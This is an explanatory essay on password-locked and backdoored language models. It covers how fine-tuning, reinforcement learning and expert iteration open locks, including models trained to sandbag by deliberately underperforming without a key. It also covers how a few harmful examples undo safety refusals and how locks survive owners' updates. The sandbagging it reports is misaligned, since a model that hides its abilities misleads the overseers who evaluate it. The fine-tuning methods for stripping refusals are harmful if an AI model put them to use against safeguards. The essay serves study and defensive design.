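
If a locked model is better than any available teacher, an outsider can't supply training answers as good as the ones they want from it. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which was better than the weak model that the locked models imitate without the key, but worse than the locked models with the key. The fine-tuned models outperformed Llama-7B, probably because they couldn't copy all its mistakes, but often performed far worse than the locked models did with the key. More answers of the same quality didn't close the gap.

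When demonstrations can't help outsiders fine-tune a lock away, scoring the model's attempts sometimes can. For example, a program can check whether submitted code works by running tests, even if it can't write a solution itself. Reinforcement learning (RL) can use such a score, but only if some of the locked model's attempts succeed.

Let p be the probability of a good answer without the key. SFT on good answers raises the shared term at a rate of 1 − p. RL that rewards each good answer with one point raises it at an average rate of p(1 − p), because the model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it. At a learning rate of 1, raising p above one half takes the following number of steps, with RL averaged over many attempts.

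| Good answers without the key at the start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 steps | 27 steps |
| 0.1% | 8 steps | about 1,100 steps |

Making the lock fifty times tighter only doubles the work of removing it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but multiplies that work by about 40 with reinforcement learning (RL). If the model never gives a good answer without the key, RL has no good answers to reinforce.

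In each round of expert iteration, the simplest RL method that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the locked model attempts 640 problems, a checker scores the attempts, and SFT trains the model on the best 64. This selection raises the share of correct solutions tenfold, up to 100%. A model that solves 5% of problems therefore trains on solutions of which about half are correct, and the next round starts from a better model. At a success rate of 0.1%, about half of all first rounds would contain no correct solution.

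They also tried repeated rounds of DPO, using pairs of attempts with different scores. Both methods recovered most of the locked performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. They recovered less in mathematics because the imitated model, Pythia-1B, solved so few problems that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution. When the locked model imitated a fixed random distribution of tokens, RL generally failed, as the calculation suggests.

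Combining poor demonstrations with a score worked better than using either alone. A short round of SFT on answers from a somewhat better model, followed by RL, often reached high performance in fewer steps than RL alone. The demonstrations only had to raise the success rate enough for RL to begin.

An owner could exploit the weakness of RL by making a locked model always refuse or fail. Taylor and colleagues discuss a related risk, that a model might underperform so consistently that RL never samples anything worth reinforcing. But such a lock would give no extra protection against SFT, whose initial gradient is largest when good answers are least likely. The lock would hold only against outsiders who can't find or write even a few good answers.

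### Locks that take longer to open

Most of these experiments add a lock to a model that already has the capability, so fine-tuning might just return the model to its earlier state. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small, 18-million-parameter models with a lock from the beginning. The models had to apply two functions, drawn from a set of 32, in sequence to four numbers. They learned to apply all 32 functions correctly when given the password, but to treat 16 of them as leaving the numbers unchanged when it was missing.

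Opening these locks took two to four times as much data as opening locks added to models that had already learned all 32 functions. Locks added with more SFT data were also harder to open. Still, a small number of demonstrations was enough to open every lock. The test used a toy task and tiny models, so the factor of two to four may not apply to language models trained on web text.

Another difference between the two kinds of lock suggests that a lock added later leaves a model partly prone to revert. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some password-locked models on a few answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. Performance rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, even though these answers were no better than the locked models' own. In the function task, the rise appeared only when the lock had been added later, a result the researchers call preliminary.

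The mix of a lock's training examples also affects how well it holds. In a further experiment in the fifteen-backdoor study, researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, to give deliberately wrong answers to olympiad maths problems and answer everything else normally. They compared versions with and without a password that restored the correct answers, and varied how many of the training examples contained it.

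They then trained each version on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model, without using the password. They switched Qwen's reasoning off for this training and back on for the test. The versions with a password recovered nearly full performance more easily than those without one. Reducing the share of password examples made the deliberate errors harder to remove, and the fifteen backdoors showed the same pattern.

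The researchers' best guess is that examples with the password keep the model's good behaviour ready for use instead of letting it weaken, so later training can easily bring it back. If they are right, these examples make the lock weaker, but the owner needs them to make sure that paying customers still get good answers. The owner can reduce their share of the training data only while the key still works well.

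This experiment also shows that outsiders can sometimes recover more capability than weak demonstrations contain. Training on GPT-4.1-nano's answers seems to have stopped Qwen from failing on purpose, and Qwen could then use its own reasoning to perform well once the researchers turned reasoning back on. By contrast, when the password-locked models learned to imitate Llama-7B's answers, they also imitated the quality of those answers.

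Designers have tried to strengthen locks by changing a model's internal representations as well as its answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a password-locked model that also uses circuit breaking, which trains the representations to differ when the password is absent, on the assumption that this makes the capability harder to elicit. An outsider can still train such a model on ordinary questions, so by the asymmetry argument, circuit breaking could make unlocking take longer but would not prevent it.

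Greenblatt and colleagues mention self-destructing models, a more aggressive approach designed to obstruct harmful fine-tuning, but did not test any. Their results apply to locks whose makers did nothing special to resist further training. The same is true of the results for Cedar and Oak, which the red team designed mainly to avoid detection.

### What lock designers tested against outsiders

Research on password-locked models aimed to unlock them. The papers that propose locks as protection focus instead on attackers who try to guess the key.

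Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM's robustness only against random wrong keys, not against fine-tuning. They conclude that it is "nearly impossible for users to bypass" the lock without legitimate credentials, but their tests support this at most for users who can only send prompts.

Someone with SudoLM's weights could train the model on protected questions paired with detailed answers. Its lock is a learned refusal, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite several papers in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a chat model's safety refusals. The failure of refusal training on Cedar and Oak doesn't suggest that SudoLM's lock would survive, because those models didn't refuse.

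Su and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the model with stolen credentials but doesn't have its weights. In line with that assumption, they test robustness by guessing wake words and do no fine-tuning. Yet they also write that "even if the model is leaked, it remains effectively unusable to adversaries". Their tests can't support that claim, because an attacker with a leaked model can fine-tune it.

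Another reason to doubt that IdentityLock would survive fine-tuning is that nine in ten of its training examples contain the wake words. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, a high share of keyed examples made the restriction easier to remove. The models and behaviours differ, so IdentityLock might not follow the same pattern, but a designer worried about stolen weights would want to test a smaller share of examples with the wake words.

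ModelLock is meant to protect leaked weights, so fine-tuning is a central threat to it. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily restore performance on ordinary images without the owner's private training data, because the locked model learned from images of a completely different kind. But they also assume the attacker wants to use the model for its owner's task, and such an attacker probably has, or can label, at least a few suitable ordinary images.

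The Spanish maths experiment is evidence against the argument about different data. That model had also learned to give good answers in one format and bad ones in another, and a few examples were enough to transfer the ability to the second. An image classifier may behave differently, particularly if oil-pastel editing changes which features it relies on. The experiment still shows that private data and a change of format aren't enough to protect a capability.

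ModelLock may also be vulnerable to an attack that needs no training. In classification tasks, the owner adds an extra class and teaches the model to assign unedited images to it. An attacker could ignore the extra class and take the most likely of the real ones. This would work only to the extent that the model still ranks the real classes correctly on unedited images.

Fine-tuning matters less for Khan's K-OTG, because a thief with the weights and code could bypass the lock by leaving out the scrambling step and the LoRA. Fine-tuning would mainly help the thief regain the improvements lost with the LoRA.

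### Whether a locked model is worth stealing

Comparing an opened lock with its keyed performance shows how much of the capability an outsider has recovered. An owner also needs to know whether the outsider has gained anything by taking the locked model instead of training a public one. Let U(n) be the performance of the stolen model, without the key, after training on n examples, and let B(n) be the performance of the best available public model after the same training. The advantage of the theft is

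U(n) − B(n).

A lock can still be useful if U(n) eventually becomes high, as long as B(n) is just as high by then, because the outsider would have done equally well without the stolen model. A lock that takes a thousand examples to open is still a poor one if fine-tuning on the same examples would have improved a public model very little.

Liu and colleagues' results include two locks with very different values of B(n), although they didn't train the locked models without the key. The first lock protects medical answers. The original Llama-2-7B scored 75.4 on them, ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions raised this to 82.2, and the locked model with its key scored 84.1. An outsider with a single good answer might gain as much as nine points by opening the locked model. One with a dataset like the owner's, which had almost 6,000 training examples, could come within two points of the unlocked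 model's score by training the public model.

The second lock protects facts about 20 invented authors. Liu and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. The original Llama-2-7B scored 0.28, and the locked model with its key scored 0.93. General training would not teach a public model these facts, so an attacker would gain much more by stealing and unlocking this model.

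Training data would also be harder to find, because the outsider doesn't know the answers. They would have to obtain the facts about one author and hope that training on them also unlocked the facts about the other 19. The MMLU experiments make this plausible, since training on a few hundred labelled questions improved answers to questions that weren't in the training data. But a lock on 20 particular names could be narrow, as Oak's was, and training might then unlock only the facts about the author it used.

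The same comparison would improve the unlocking experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues measured recovery against the keyed model, which suits an auditor who wants to know what the model can do. To measure how much a thief gains, they would also need to train the original, unlocked base model on the same one, four or 512 answers. If it improved as fast as the locked model, the demonstrations would be teaching the task rather than exposing a hidden ability. That is unlikely for the hardest tasks because there are so few examples, but the 10-point gains in unlocked models show that the effect isn't always negligible.

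### Outsiders without the weights

An outsider who can only send prompts loses the advantage described at the start, because they can write ordinary questions but can't train the model on them. They also can't copy a locked capability by collecting the model's answers, since they receive only refusals or answers no better than a weak model's. They can only try to guess the key or find another prompt that unlocks the capability.

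Prompting was a much less reliable way to open the auditing game's locks. Taylor and colleagues tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, and Cedar improved less than some models that had no hidden capability. One stronger form of prompting is to write the first words of the model's response. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* describes this as partly recovering a locked capability without training. A company can block it by not letting users write any part of the response.

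A supervised fine-tuning service gives an outsider much of the advantage of having the weights. The outsider uploads questions and good answers, and the company that holds the weights does the training. The demonstrations that unlocked Cedar, Oak and the password-locked models would fit in a very small file. The outsider doesn't control the learning rate, the number of passes or which weights change, so one demonstration might not be enough if the service allowed only a few passes. The outsider could respond by uploading more demonstrations.

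Outsiders can use such a service for RL even though it offers only SFT. In expert iteration, the outsider collects the model's attempts through the ordinary interface, scores them on their own computer, uploads the best as training data and repeats the process with the new model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning access is enough for this, though more complex behaviour might require an AI company's expertise in RL.

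Su and colleagues designed IdentityLock to guard against the misuse of leaked credentials. If the stolen credentials allow only queries, the attacker has to find the wake words. If they also allow further fine-tuning of the locked model, the attacker can try to train the refusals away. A company that relies on such a lock should therefore use separate credentials for querying and training, and keep the training credentials out of its products.

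## Whether a lock survives its owner's later updates

The owner of a locked model may update it to add a skill, refresh its knowledge or repeat its safety training. Any of these updates can stop the key from working or cause the model to give protected answers without it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 44% of organisations piloting AI models in 2024 relied on frequent updates, often weekly or monthly.

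### How one update can cause either failure

We can see why the contents of the update matter by again treating the original spam filter as a lock. Its shared term starts at −3 and the key's weight starts at 6. The table gives the probability of a good answer after 100 steps at a learning rate of 1, where each step uses one example of each listed kind.

| Update data | Good answer with the key | Good answer without the key |
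|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Refusals without the key | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Good answers without the key | above 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Good answers with the key | above 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Good answers with the key and refusals without it | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Training on refusals lowers the shared term, which keyed questions also depend on, so the key gets weaker. Training on good answers without the key raises the shared term and opens the lock, just as an outsider's training would. Even training on keyed answers opens the lock slightly, because it raises the shared term along with the key's own weight. Only the combination in the last row improves both numbers.

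Safety training data contains many refusals, usually of requests without a key. If those requests overlap with the protected topics, the model may learn to refuse paying customers who use the key too. A knowledge refresh may instead open the lock, because training on new documents about a protected topic works like training on good answers without the key. The lock may also be too narrow to cover facts that the owner adds later. Training on a skill unrelated to the protected topics could weaken the key, open the lock or do neither, depending on how its gradient lines up with the lock's, as in the first-order rule.

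Changing the prompt format can disable a key even if the model isn't trained further. Su and colleagues note that IdentityLock's wake words work only in the position they had in the training data. An owner who moved them while redesigning the prompt would therefore lock out every customer.

### Locked models after ordinary fine-tuning

The main experiments on SudoLM, IdentityLock and K-OTG measure each lock as its designer first trained it. *Backdoor4Good* tests the effect of later updates more directly. Li and colleagues further fine-tuned the models that had learned their access lock and three other triggered behaviours. One update used Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers, and the other used programming data.

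The behaviours often survived the Dolly update but were more likely to weaken after the programming update. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the new data differs from the data that installed the trigger. In some models, the trigger for safe refusals was especially sensitive to updates. When a behaviour weakened, the trigger mostly just produced it less often, and the model did not start behaving erratically.

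All four triggers are in the system prompt. They last best if later training leaves system prompts alone and worst if it adds strong or competing instructions there. An owner whose new data begins with system prompts therefore has more reason to retest the key than one whose data contains only questions and answers.

Li and colleagues plot how often the trigger works after each update, but not how often the behaviour appears without it, which an owner also needs to know. For the access lock, they count how often the model announces that it has granted access. That rate could stay the same even if the model's medical answers got worse, or if it started giving them to people without the key.

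Wang and colleagues studied the second failure, leakage, in image classifiers and in text models such as BERT. Earlier locks for such models either train the network to work only on inputs that a secret key has altered, or hide the key in the network's weights. They report that after an update, the earlier locks they compared allowed 76–93% accuracy without the key, although their abstract gives 87% as the highest figure. Updating a classifier usually means training it on ordinary inputs with correct labels, which is the third row of the table above, so leakage is the expected failure. In the language-model tests, the keys weakened instead, possibly because Dolly and programming data contain few or no medical answers.

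### Secret prompts that identify an owner

Backdoors used to prove ownership provide indirect evidence. An owner can plant a backdoor in a model so that its response to a secret input later proves where the model came from. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) proposed such marks for neural networks, and *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) uses them in open language models. Summarising such work, Li and colleagues write that these marks often withstand fine-tuning better than watermarks in the generated text, and Khan describes fingerprints as resilient to later fine-tuning.

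One of the four behaviours in *Backdoor4Good* is a mark of this sort. The model prints a fixed line naming its maker when the trigger is present, and otherwise introduces itself as a generic assistant. All four models learned this perfectly, but not all of them did so with the access lock.

A mark is easier to preserve through an update than a lock, because it links one rare input to one short reply, and the update's training data is unlikely to contain either. A lock has to restrict answers to every question on a protected topic, however it is phrased, and the data may well include such ordinary questions. The lock's key also has to restore a whole capability, which a model can gradually lose while still producing a memorised reply.

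A mark can still work after fine-tuning removes most of its strength, because its owner can try several prompts. A lock may fail after losing very little, because an attacker can also try repeatedly. Suppose fine-tuning has left each of ten secret prompts with a 30% chance of drawing its set reply. If the chances are independent, at least one prompt works 97% of the time, which may be enough to identify the model. If a locked model wrongly answers 5% of unkeyed questions, someone who rephrases a question ten times gets an answer 40% of the time, again assuming independence.

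### A secret prefix that restores refusals

Companies that fine-tune models on customers' data face a related problem, because a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, propose that the company add some harmful questions with safe answers to the customer's data, with a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before each question. The company then adds the same prefix to every question the finished model receives.

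They fine-tuned two chat models on 100 harmful examples, with or without 11 safety examples. The table gives the share of harmful test questions that the models did not refuse, using a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | Prefix in the test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No | 3% | 5% |
| 100 harmful examples | No | 95% | 76% |
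| The same, plus 11 plain safety examples | No | 35% | 60% |
| The same, plus 11 prefixed safety examples | Yes | 4% | 15% |
| The same, plus 11 prefixed safety examples | No | 26% | – |

The link between prefix and refusal must come from the training, because adding the prefix to the Llama model trained on plain safety examples hardly helped (33% instead of 35%). The method worked about as well with LoRA as with full-weight fine-tuning.

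In this experiment, the company adds the prefixed examples to the same run as the harmful ones, so the results don't show whether the trigger would survive later fine-tuning. *Backdoor4Good* describes the experiment as evidence that it would, and others sometimes read it that way too. The results do support putting lock data into every update.

The prefix also works in the opposite way to a key, because it switches refusals on, whereas a lock has to refuse when no special text is present. The plain safety examples are therefore the closer comparison, and with 11 of them the models still answered 35% and 60% of harmful questions. So a few examples can be enough to tie a behaviour to a secret string but far too few to maintain a general restriction. This is a harsher test than an honest owner's update would be, because the owner would not knowingly fill it with unkeyed answers to protected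 questions.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on 1,000 harmless examples of a useful task. The share of harmful questions it did not refuse rose from 3.3% to 6.5% after training on dialogue summaries and to 8.7% after training on database queries. Neither dataset directly trained the model to stop refusing. The rises are small, but they could matter to an owner who updates a model every month if they add up.

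### Ways to maintain a lock

The most direct remedy is to mix lock data into every update, as in the last row of the spam-filter table. In the experiments with the secret prefix, this reduced performance on the new task only slightly. When the training data combined 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples, adding the 11 prefixed safety examples lowered the summary score from 0.48 to 0.46 and cut the share of harmful questions the model did not refuse from 72% to 11%.

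The lock data needs to cover everything the lock restricts. With one safety example from each of 11 categories of harm, the Llama model failed to refuse 4% of harmful questions, compared with 8% for examples chosen at random and 21% for examples written by a language model. Su and colleagues' "overlap" recipe is also useful, because it lets the owner add refusals without giving up good examples. Every question appears in the training data with the wake words and its correct answer, and some questions appear again without the wake words and with a refusal.

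To mix in lock data, the owner must store the protected questions and answers and process them again in each update. The owner also faces the trade-off described in the previous section, because a high share of keyed examples may make the lock easier for outsiders to remove.

An owner can instead update the model first and lock it again afterwards. Training a simple lock takes little time. Li and colleagues needed between 142 and 247 seconds to train the access lock into each of their models, with peak memory of 26 to 41 gigabytes. The locked model should also be usable, judging by one of SudoLM's locks, which Liu and colleagues built in this order. They taught Llama-2-7B facts about invented authors, then locked some of those facts. Teaching the facts lowered the model's MMLU score from 45.8% to 42.3%, but the score was 42.6% after locking, and the score for recalling the facts with the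 key fell only from 0.947 to 0.933.

That model had no earlier lock. If an owner locks an already locked model again with a new key, the old key may still work, because the new data doesn't necessarily train the model to reject it. It is cleaner to keep an unlocked master copy, update that, and lock a fresh copy for each release. Then no lock has to survive an update, and the owner can change the key each time, which is otherwise difficult with SudoLM because its key is fixed. However, the owner must guard an unlocked model and send out a complete new model after every change.

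#### Confining updates to the key

AdaLoc, the method that Wang, Ma and colleagues propose, avoids sending out a new model by making part of the network the key. The owner ranks the neurons or image filters in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights and selects the top 5%. If S is the set of positions of the selected weights, the key is

κ = {(i, θᵢ) : i in S},

a list of positions and the values that belong there. The released model has zeros in those positions, and an authorised user writes the values back.

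To update the model, the owner trains only the weights in S and freezes the rest. Setting S to zero afterwards gives exactly the locked model that users already have, so the update can't make the locked model leak. Users need only a new key to get the update. Wang and colleagues report that models with the key matched or beat full fine-tuning on six image and text benchmarks, while accuracy without the key fell to about chance, for example 1.02% on a test with 100 classes.

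The paper's theory only partly supports the second result. Setting the largest weights in each of L layers to zero, where α is the fraction removed, multiplies the main term of the paper's bound on output variance by at most (1 − α)ᴸ. For α = 0.05 and 12 layers, this factor is 0.54. But shrinking all the scores by the same proportion leaves the top-scoring label unchanged, so a drop in variance does not by itself make a classifier useless, and the measured accuracy is better evidence.

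The design has other drawbacks. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 5% of the weights would be 400 million numbers, or 800 megabytes at two bytes each, so the key is a large file rather than a short phrase. Removing the key disables the whole model, so the design doesn't suit an owner who wants to restrict only medical answers. An old key also keeps working indefinitely, because the locked weights never change and the old values still restore the old version. The experiments used classifiers, so they don't show that training 5% of the weights is enough to update a large chat model.

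#### Moving the check out of the weights

K-OTG keeps its gate outside the learned weights, so updating those weights shouldn't disturb it. The gate slowed Llama-3.2-3B from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second, although Khan expects faster code to reduce the slowdown. The owner has to retest the lock after changes to the serving software too, because the protection disappears if a new version leaves the gate out.

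A company that runs the model on its own servers can also check users' identities before their questions reach the model. It might send authorised users to a full model and everyone else to a restricted one, or filter a single model's answers. Liu and colleagues object that separate models require more training and maintenance. They also expect a filter to refuse too often, because an answer can mix public and protected knowledge, and the filter may have to reject the whole answer.

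A login check has both of these drawbacks, but no update to the weights can damage it, and the company can cancel a stolen credential at once. For a hosted model, these advantages probably outweigh the extra maintenance when a leak would do serious harm. The company can still train a lock into the model as a second barrier, since a login check does nothing once someone has copied the full model. But the learned lock may not last long if the thief can fine-tune the copy.

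### One update from start to release

Suppose a company has a model that answers medical questions only when the prompt includes a secret key, and otherwise refuses. The company wants to teach the model about new drugs and repeat its safety training. The update contains 2,000 questions and answers about the drugs, none with the key, and 1,000 refusals of dangerous requests, some about medicines.

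Before training, the company saves a copy of the model and sets limits for release. General ability and keyed performance on existing topics may each fall by at most three points, and the model may answer at most 2% of medical questions without the key or with a wrong one. The results below are invented.

| Invented example | Before the update | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed performance, existing topics | 84% correct | 70% correct | 83% correct |
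| Keyed performance, new drugs | 15% correct | 76% correct | 77% correct |
| Unkeyed performance, existing topics | 1% answered | 6% answered | 1% answered |
| Unkeyed performance, new drugs | 1% answered | 64% answered | 1% answered |
| Wrong keys, all medical topics | 1% answered | 9% answered | 1% answered |
| General ability | 65% correct | 66% correct | 65% correct |

The first attempt causes both failures at once. The refusals weaken the key on existing topics, and the unkeyed drug answers open the lock. Ordinary tests would still suggest a success, because the model can answer questions about the new drugs and its general ability is intact. The new drugs should be tested separately, because if they made up a tenth of the unkeyed questions, the combined rate would be only 12%.

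The company could train the failed model on more refusals, but this might only suppress the leak, which a later update could bring back. So it starts again from the saved copy. Every drug question now appears once with the key and a full answer, and once without the key and with a refusal. Some of the refused questions include a wrong key. The company also adds keyed questions about the medicines in the safety data, with good answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those topics altogether.

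The wrong keys in the test should include random strings, retired keys, keys for other roles and strings that nearly match the real key. The test should also measure the model's general ability with and without the key, since customers will use the model both ways.

If a model answers one of 100 questions asked without the key, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, so checking the 2% limit takes closer to 1,000 questions.

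Finally, the company should compare each release with the originally locked model, not only with the previous version. Five updates that each reduced keyed performance by three points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they would lower it from 84% to 69%.
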